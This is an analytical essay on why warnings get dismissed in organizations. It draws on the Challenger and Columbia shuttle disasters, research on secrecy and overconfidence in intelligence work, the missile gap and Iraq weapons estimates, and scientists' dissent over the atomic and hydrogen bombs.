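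The 24 safe flights that NASA's managers pointed to could not support a risk estimate as low as 1 in 100,000. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 percent. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39 percent if the risk is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

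Feynman also objected to how managers used the term "safety factor". Gas had burned an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. A bridge designed to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three, but if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed. The O-rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant that nobody fully understood the joint.

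### Three explanations

Several researchers have attributed the Challenger launch to groupthink. In 1989 James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements about the decision from the Rogers Commission's report, each as evidence for or against one of Janis's causes or symptoms of groupthink. They found that the balance of evidence shifted toward groupthink in the 24 hours before the launch. Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck argued in 1991 that the managers who made the decision were a cohesive group, cut off from the engineers who knew most and led by people with an obvious preference. They proposed adding time pressure to the theory.

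Some of the evidence fits groupthink. When Reinartz asked for objections and heard none, NASA's managers took the silence for agreement. Marshall's director, William Lucas, later heard that Marshall and Thiokol were unanimous. He told the commission that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

Groupthink is mainly a theory about people who keep their doubts to themselves, but the engineers voiced theirs for hours. Boisjoly fell silent at the end because he had already made his case and thought managers had the right to decide. It is also unclear who the group was, since the contractor and its customer were conferring by telephone from three sites. The four Thiokol managers who met in private are the best candidates, but they had just heard the objections and knew that their engineers still held them. Esser and Lindoerfer also drew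 their statements from an inquiry that had already found the decision process flawed, so their coding can't independently test whether it was flawed.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a danger sign as normal because earlier instances did no harm. In her account, engineers and managers had examined burned O-rings after repeated flights, followed the proper procedures and agreed each time that the risk was acceptable. She argued that the managers did not knowingly break rules to stay on schedule. Boisjoly had been part of this process, and one chart he showed on January 27 summarized why Thiokol had been willing to keep flying. Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organization's layers and division of labor hide information even though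 nobody intends to conceal it.

Normalization explains the years before the accident very well, and it also explains why Lund's recommendation sounded strange to NASA. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol had said that the next flight could behave the same way and that this was acceptable. Now it wanted a limit that would have ruled out flying even one degree colder than that flight. But normalization does not fully explain the night of Lund's recommendation, because the engineers had not accepted flights as cold as this one, and said so.

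The Rogers Commission explained the reversal more simply, concluding that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. They had a motive, since Boisjoly had warned the previous summer that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the joint. NASA was under pressure too. It had flown nine missions in 1985, was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, and had already called off Challenger's launch once that day because of high winds.

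Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much. Hardy had also said he would not overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Thiokol probably gave way because its managers could tell what NASA wanted, even without an order. But pressure alone does not explain why NASA's managers would risk a shuttle to avoid a short delay. They had to believe that the risk was small, and they had come to believe it because shuttles had flown safely for years with burned seals.

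Normalization and schedule pressure together explain more about the disasters than groupthink does. The engineers noticed the danger and spoke up, but the people above them did not believe the warning and did not pass it on. Encouraging engineers to speak more freely would have done little about either failure.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and made a hole in its left wing. As the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven more people.

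Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how early design engineers had feared that debris would damage the shuttle's heat shield, parts of which a thumbnail could mark. But pieces of foam ranging from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase kept coming off, the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. The board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam from the same part of the tank had come off on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, such a piece had struck a booster. Managers let the shuttle keep flying while they investigated.

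The board used Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, to describe both cases. This is not quite independent support for her theory, since she helped the board. Still, the pattern was very similar even though foam and O-rings were different hazards, handled by different people 17 years apart.

The day after the launch, engineers who studied the film saw the foam hit the wing but could not see how much damage it had done. NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, testified that NASA's bureaucracy had kept it from accepting an offer of pictures from the government's mapping and imagery agency, the journalist Tim Furniss reported.

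Managers wanted to know who had a firm requirement for the pictures. The engineers wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they could not show that they needed them without already knowing. Like Thiokol's engineers, they had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about the decision not to seek pictures but never sent it to the managers. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Holding back the email was closer to organizational silence than anything Boisjoly did. Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew.

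Schedule pressure had returned before the Columbia accident. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers worried that a foam investigation would delay later launches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It blamed reliance on past success and barriers that stifled professional disagreement. NASA reorganized its safety offices after Challenger and set up an independent technical authority after Columbia.

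### Pressure without classification

Secrecy played a small part in the Columbia disaster. The best cameras belonged to the military and the intelligence agencies, and what they could photograph was secret. Wayne Hale, a manager who agreed to look into one of the requests for pictures of the shuttle, had a Top Secret clearance and had learned in an earlier job how to ask for them. Most of the engineers who wanted pictures could not have found out how useful they would be. But managers turned the requests down mainly because they thought foam could not do serious damage.

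The shuttle disasters were failures of a civilian agency that worked largely in the open. They show that mission pressure can lead managers to dismiss a warning even when the work is not classified. Because there was no secret NASA shuttle program for comparison, they can't be used to measure how much worse secrecy would make the problem.

Openness did not prevent the disasters. The O-ring problem was not classified, but John Young, NASA's chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Outsiders could have understood the danger, but they had no reason to read Thiokol's test reports.

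The shuttle program's openness helped more after the Challenger accident than before it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission about the engineers' objections, and he and Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified in public. When Thiokol took McDonald off his job, members of Congress protested, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. An engineer in a classified program could have told the same things to an investigator with a security clearance, but the public would not have heard them, and far fewer people would have known to defend him.

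## Secret information and overconfidence

The NASA managers who disbelieved the warning about Challenger's O-rings had seen much the same evidence as the engineers. In a secret program, by contrast, the official responsible for acting on a warning often knows things that the person giving it does not. The official can always assume that those things answer the objection, and so may ignore a sound warning.

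### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser, asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Kissinger had already seen plenty of top secret material as a consultant, but Ellsberg told him that he would soon receive perhaps 15 or 20 special clearances above top secret, and described how they would affect him. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the passage from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

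At first Kissinger would be exhilarated. Almost at once he would also feel like a fool for having written about presidents' decisions for years without this information. That feeling would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to reading secret reports every day, forget he had ever done without them, and think everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how much the reports left out and how often they were wrong.

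In the meantime, Kissinger would find it hard to learn from anybody without the same clearances. As he listened to an expert, he would wonder what the expert would say with the same information. He would eventually find this so tiring that he stopped listening. He would also have to lie to people without the clearances about what he knew, so he would come to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

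Ellsberg published this account more than 30 years after the conversation, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review in The Nation, cautions that his understanding of his relations with others is open to question. But the process he describes is plausible whatever his exact words were, partly because it starts from a reasonable question.

Suppose an official puts the chance of some danger at 10 percent, and an outside expert warns him of it. Such experts warn 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it is not. If he takes her warning at face value, he should raise his estimate to 31 percent. But if he thinks it 75 percent likely that secret facts make her opinion worthless, so that she is equally likely to warn or not whether or not the danger is real, he should raise it only to 13 percent. The smaller increase is correct if he is right about the secret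 facts, but Ellsberg complained that officials stop checking whether they are right.

An official could instead show the expert the secrets and ask again. Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who had worked in President Johnson's White House, defended this practice when he wrote to Kissinger in July 1971, just after Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bator (1971) was troubled by a report that the White House might respond to the leak by cutting off outsiders' clearances. He thought this could do the country great harm, because the government needed to be able to consult the right outsiders at short notice. In 1976 the CIA went further and let a panel of outside critics, Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. However, outsiders who are given clearances may come to share the insiders' pride in keeping secrets, and they then have a clearance they could lose.

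### The secrecy heuristic

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. Its three experiments changed only the label on a piece of information.

*How Secrecy Can Distort Data* (2013), a New Yorker article, describes the first two experiments. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and judged whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one good and one bad fact about each. Some were told that the bad facts were classified and the good ones public, and others were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the bad facts were secret and 3.01 when the good facts were.

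In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on the sale of fighter jets. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and the researchers described one of them as formerly classified. Students rated the council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. For both papers together, Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives averages of 7.46 and 6.93. If the groups were about equal in size, the label had almost no effect on ratings of the State Department's paper. Richey reports the overall difference as statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.24, which would not be significant. She probably meant 0.024.

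The third experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it. Legislators and journalists who oversee such decisions may therefore judge them less critically after hearing that they rested on secret evidence.

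These differences are moderate, between about 5 and 12 percent of the length of each scale, and whether they show a mistake is debatable. In the comments on Richey's post, someone signing as Dick Heuer, the name of a well-known CIA writer on analytic error, objected that secret reports may well be more accurate than newspapers, in which case the label is evidence about quality. Kristan Wheaton, who was working with Richey, replied that the participants had judged identical text. That does not quite answer the objection, because a reader who cannot check a paper's claims has to guess how good its sources were.

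Studies of students and online volunteers who have never handled secret documents can show that people naturally make the inference, but not whether officials outgrow it. By Ellsberg's account, officials would be most prone to it in their first years and improve later. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies whose participants were more like those officials. In one, a mix of intelligence students and professionals gave more weight to secret information than to open sources, but not when the problem was simpler. The other found no such effect among professional analysts who saw only ratings and other details about each item, without its content.

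Insiders have also complained about this habit. Mercado (2005), in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, wrote in the CIA's journal that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume secretly acquired information is superior. Pfaff and Miller (2021), in *From a Whisper to a Shout*, wrote that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified sources, and that this preference sometimes reduces accuracy. These are experienced opinions, not measurements. Pfaff and Miller also note that policymakers often turn to television, newspapers and the internet because secret reports arrive too slowly, so officials do not ignore open sources altogether.

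### More information and more confidence

Secret reports also add to the amount an official reads. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a case history of a man called Joseph Kidd in four installments. After each one they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behavior and attitudes, choosing among five answers, and estimated how likely they were to be right. Between the first installment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26 to 28 percent, not much better than guessing, while their confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent.

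Later researchers found similar results in other fields. Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov reported in 2007 that people predicting basketball games from statistics became more confident and less accurate when they also learned the teams' names. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found in 2008 that when people received statistics about college football games in batches, their confidence kept rising after their accuracy had leveled off. Heuer had already applied earlier findings of this kind to intelligence. He argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that once experienced analysts have the minimum information they need, more information generally makes them more confident but no more accurate.

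The effect depends heavily on what the extra information is. In these experiments, most of it did little to help participants answer the questions, and Oskamp's participants never learned which answers they had got right. Secret information that bears directly on a question, such as a photograph of an empty launch site, is more useful than another page about Kidd's schooldays.

Working analysts may even be underconfident. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, cite studies in which intelligence forecasts were more cautious than the outcomes warranted. The largest study covered more than 1,500 Canadian forecasts, and van Gerwen and colleagues note that the underconfidence was greater in forecasts that mattered for policy. Mandel and Tetlock worry that constant warnings against overconfidence will make analysts hedge even more.

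This is consistent with Ellsberg's claim, which was about the people who read intelligence. Analysts expect blame for a bold forecast that fails, but a senior official who privately dismisses an adviser makes no forecast that anyone could score for accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that even written estimates mostly went unscored in the United States. They add that many scholars and officials think intelligence agencies' poor reputation rests on a handful of cases.

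### Did amateurs beat analysts with clearances?

Comparing forecasters who have secret information with forecasters who do not is one way to measure how much the information helps. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that top amateur forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. The amateurs were part of the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a government-funded forecasting tournament. Many people have since repeated the figure as though it were conclusive.

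Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, and his colleagues later made the main comparison, using 139 questions about world events from 2013 and 2014 that both the project and the analysts had answered. The analysts had used an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. The project's best method scored about 0.15, which was 35 percent lower than the analysts' market, at about 0.23.

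These are Brier scores, so lower is better. On a question with two possible outcomes, the score is found by taking the difference between the probability given to each outcome and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), squaring both differences, and adding them. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Someone who always gives the likelier outcome 92 percent, and is right 92 percent of the time, scores about 0.15. If both figures are 87 percent, the score is about 0.23. Both sides were therefore fairly good, and the gap between them was real but not enormous.

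Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say that the winning method combined ordinary forecasters with the project's elite "superforecasters", so the study did not test the elite alone. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and say they do not know where the 30 percent figure came from.

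Forecasting researchers have raised more serious objections. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the winning method weighted people by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. Goldstein's team chose this method after the fact, though several others did almost as well. The analysts' market apparently had little trading, and such markets tend to do worse than well-combined polls. The project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. A commenter on the review added that analysts may have been answering questions far from their specialties.

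Most of the 35 percent therefore probably reflects a better way of combining forecasts. The near tie between the two markets is more informative, because it suggests that access to secrets gave the analysts no obvious advantage on these questions, although thin trading may have kept prices from reflecting some of what they knew. But the questions were about public events, which an amateur can follow in the news, whereas an outsider judging the safety of a secret reactor can't look up its test results.

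Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that the intelligence agencies' prediction market for analysts was more accurate than the agencies' traditional reports on the same questions. The reports mostly expressed probabilities in words such as "likely", so five analysts who had not worked on them estimated the probabilities they implied. These analysts had first given their own forecasts, and reading the reports did not, on average, make them more accurate.

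Mandel (2019), in *Too Soon to Tell*, replied that the result depended on who read the reports. The reports' average score ranged from 0.145 with one reader to 0.362 with another, and readers who were better forecasters themselves also drew more accurate forecasts from the reports. Stastny and Lehner published a response, but a range that wide makes the reports' true accuracy very uncertain. People with clearances produced both the market forecasts and the reports, so the comparison cannot show how secret information affects accuracy.

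### The missile gap

People with secret information are sometimes right. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans expected the Soviets to build long-range missiles much faster than the United States. The official intelligence estimate in early 1960 was that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because secret flights by U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not publish what they had found.

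Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960 and soon covered far more ground. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg later gave the true number as four. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and held to a higher figure, so good secret evidence did not persuade everyone who saw it. The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate, since it was asking for missiles of its own.

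Many of the people planning for nuclear war had no clearance to see the photographs. By Ellsberg's account, they included most of his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who had spent years studying the danger of a Soviet surprise attack. An official who had seen the photographs would have been right to discount these experts' advice, since seeing the photographs would have led them to change it, but it was a mistake to leave them working from the wrong number.

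### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate, written in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following March. American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. It blamed groupthink, but used the word loosely to describe a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It did not show that a close-knit group had suppressed its doubts to preserve agreement. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that the agencies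 had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments. It found that the president's daily intelligence briefings were even more alarming than the estimate, and that their repetition made a few sources look like many.

Secrecy about sources made this worse. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him but would not let the Americans question him, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. The Senate committee also criticized the CIA for keeping information about its informants from analysts who needed it. Readers who assume that secret information is better are especially likely to misjudge such reports, because the rules that protect a source also keep them from seeing its weaknesses.

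Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2004, and ODNI's later standards for analysts address some of these faults. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the standards, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. An ombudsman checks whether reports comply.

Some of the estimate's critics had security clearances. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary rockets. The estimate recorded this disagreement, but the published summary largely left it out.

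United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could visit places that the agencies had mostly seen from above. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that the tubes were probably for rockets. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. He argued that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before, which was true of the years before 1991. Cheney also had access to secret reports that supported his view, but the inspectors had better information on this question.

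Secrecy was only part of the cause. Several foreign intelligence services and many outside experts also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, and Iraq had hidden such programs in the past. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, though neither examined how policymakers used the intelligence. Some senior officials already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, and might have dismissed the inspectors even without secret reports.

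## Scientists' dissent over the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Most of the scientists who objected to American plans for nuclear weapons in the 1940s had to make their case inside the government because the weapons were secret, whereas the inspectors who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program could speak publicly. In 1945 some of the scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb asked officials not to use it on Japan without warning. In 1949 the government's senior scientific advisers opposed an urgent program to build the hydrogen bomb. Both groups warned of the dangers they saw, but the government went ahead.

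These scientists warned about how a working weapon would affect the world, not about a piece of equipment, as the Challenger engineers did. Those effects depend on politics as much as on physics, so officials could reasonably doubt that physicists were the best judges of them.

At least one scientist left instead of arguing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. By his later account, he asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its effort. He agreed not to tell his colleagues the reason, so his resignation did not alert them to his objection. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true.

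### The Franck Report

By mid-1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor, had finished most of its work for the bomb, so its scientists had time to think about what came next. Their chief, Arthur Compton, was one of four scientists advising the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May to consider atomic policy. Compton briefed the laboratory on the committee's views on June 2. The briefing led to a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. On June 11, seven scientists chaired by the physicist James Franck finished a report.

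In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) predicted that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Scientists abroad knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union probably had uranium somewhere in its huge territory. Having more bombs would not make the United States safe, they argued, because an outnumbered enemy might be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few large cities. They believed that only an international agreement could remove the danger, and that other countries would hardly trust such a proposal from a nation that had secretly built the weapon and used it without warning.

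The Franck Report suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterward if the Allies and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. The report also argued that even if an agreement on international control was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because an arms race would start in earnest once the world knew that it worked. The United States should use the extra time to increase its lead.

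The first part of the Franck Report's forecast was accurate, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The argument for delay was weaker than the scientists could have known, because Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project and keeping quiet would have gained less time than they hoped. The scientists also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within days of the two bombings, though historians still argue about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed.

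Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, but one of Stimson's aides put him off with a false statement, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A military censor later altered the copies in ink, softening the wording of the report's request that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone" and blotting out another sentence.

### The scientific panel's answer

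The Interim Committee had favored using the bomb without warning since the start of June. It now asked its four scientific advisers, Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, about the weapon's first use.

In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply of less than two pages, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration and hoped to outlaw atomic weapons, while others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. Compton and his colleagues leaned toward military use. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking how they might cooperate.

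On June 21 the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about the demonstration. According to the Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, the committee decided that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It adopted the panel's other recommendation only in part, deciding that Truman should mention a new weapon to the Soviet leaders at the coming Potsdam conference.

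Officials had practical objections to a demonstration. The bomb might fail, the United States would have very few bombs, and if it named a target in Japan in advance, the Japanese might move prisoners of war there. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, says that Stimson and his advisers found the Franck Report's recommendations unpersuasive. That is probably true of its main proposal, but they mostly knew the report through the panel's brief summary. The summary mentioned the worry that using the bomb would harm later negotiations but left out the forecast that made the worry serious.

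The panel ended by saying that it had no special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Yet it had just judged whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, which was largely a political and military question. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel's members had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan. They had been told that an invasion was inevitable and did not know whether Japan might surrender without one. The committee thus relied on advisers with only part of the relevant information to judge the alternatives.

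Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee, also dissented. He wrote on June 27 that Japan should receive a warning two or three days before the attack. Despite his clearance and senior position, he did not change the decision either.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took his objections to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass them to Truman. After the Franck Report failed too, Szilard tried a petition.

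Szilard toned down his petition over several drafts. The final version, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, Truman was to make the decision himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved. On July 26 the Allies published terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government dismissed them. Szilard's request was closer to what happened than his reputation as an opponent of the bombing suggests, though he could fairly have objected that the declaration left the emperor's fate unclear and never mentioned an atomic bomb.

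Sources give different numbers of signatures because there were several drafts and two main sites. The July 17 petition has 70 signatures, from Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago. *Unexpected Opposition*, also on the Atomic Archive website, gives 88, probably because it includes 18 people who signed a similar text at Oak Ridge. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) gives a range of 65 to 150 across the drafts. Seventy is the right figure for the document addressed to Truman, and roughly twice as many scientists signed some petition of this kind.

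None of these figures measures opinion across the Manhattan Project. Under Groves's rule of compartmentalization, most employees did not know they were working on a bomb. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest recalls meetings at Oak Ridge on the political future of atomic energy. The petition spread quickly there until the military stopped it. Officers argued that it endangered security by implying that the project had a usable weapon, an objection that would have applied to any petition against using the bomb.

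At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller had a copy of Szilard's petition and meant to collect signatures. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Oppenheimer had just advised the government on the use of the bomb himself. But Teller told this story after the two men had become enemies. In a letter to Szilard at the time, he gave reasons of his own, including that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed that the military had long since decided to use the bomb.

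The petition then went up the chain of command, as Groves had insisted, from Szilard to Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on about August 1, a week after the order to drop the bombs had gone out and five days before Hiroshima. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Delays of a few days at each step were enough to stop the petition without anyone having to forbid it.

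Groves was also looking for a way to punish Szilard. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. If Szilard had disclosed secrets, he might have violated the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", since he had refused to discuss some of his work. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum says that few signers continued in weapons work after the war, many because they could not get a clearance but others because they objected to the work.

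### One poll, two results

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. In July, 150 of them, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled, chose among five options. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these figures:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way that would most effectively bring a quick surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
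| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

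The first three options, which all allow full military use in the end, received 131 votes, or 87 percent. *Unexpected Opposition* says that somebody manipulated the figures to suggest that 87 percent of the scientists favored some sort of military use. The sum is correct, but the middle three options, which all call for a demonstration first, received 124 votes, or 83 percent. Readers would think that the scientists supported the plan if they saw only the 87 percent figure, and that they opposed it if they saw only the 83 percent figure.

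The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also ambiguous. It could mean bombing a remote military target or bombing a city once and then pausing. When Compton forwarded the results, he reported that this option had the most support and matched his own preference. An official could therefore regard Hiroshima as the demonstration and Truman's warning afterward as the new chance to surrender. Daniels had not asked voters which meaning they intended, and many probably had something less destructive in mind.

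### The advisers oppose the Super

The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 started the second dispute. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap and designers could keep adding it, so there was no obvious limit to the size of the explosion.

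On October 5, Lewis Strauss called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program. Teller, Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, also campaigned for such an effort, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The commission referred the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer whose technical advice had almost always prevailed. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October.

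The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended making more atomic bombs, and smaller ones for battlefield use. But none of the eight members would endorse a high-priority program for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. They noted that scientists could not learn whether a design worked without building and exploding one, and that the weapon might cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage. It would also carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further. Even so, they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

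The members disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought it should. They said the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They also argued that American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built and used a Super. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

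This near-unanimity deserves some suspicion, because *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that opinions had moved quickly. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the Super, and nine days later he signed the unconditional renunciation. On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon, and Rabi also disagreed with Conant. Several participants later described Conant as the leader of the opposition to the weapon, and Oppenheimer said years afterward that going along with him had been a mistake. Glenn Seaborg, who was in Sweden, had written that he could not conclude that the country should not build it, but nobody has established whether Oppenheimer presented the letter at the meeting.

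The advisers' shared opposition to the Super looks a little like groupthink. But the minority put its own view in writing, and nobody wanted to change position when the committee met again in December, which is evidence against groupthink. Still, Galison and Bernstein find gaps in the advisers' reasoning. The advisers did not explain why they now opposed the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947. The majority thought the United States would be safe without the weapon even if the Soviet Union had it. The minority implied otherwise, and neither group responded to the other's view.

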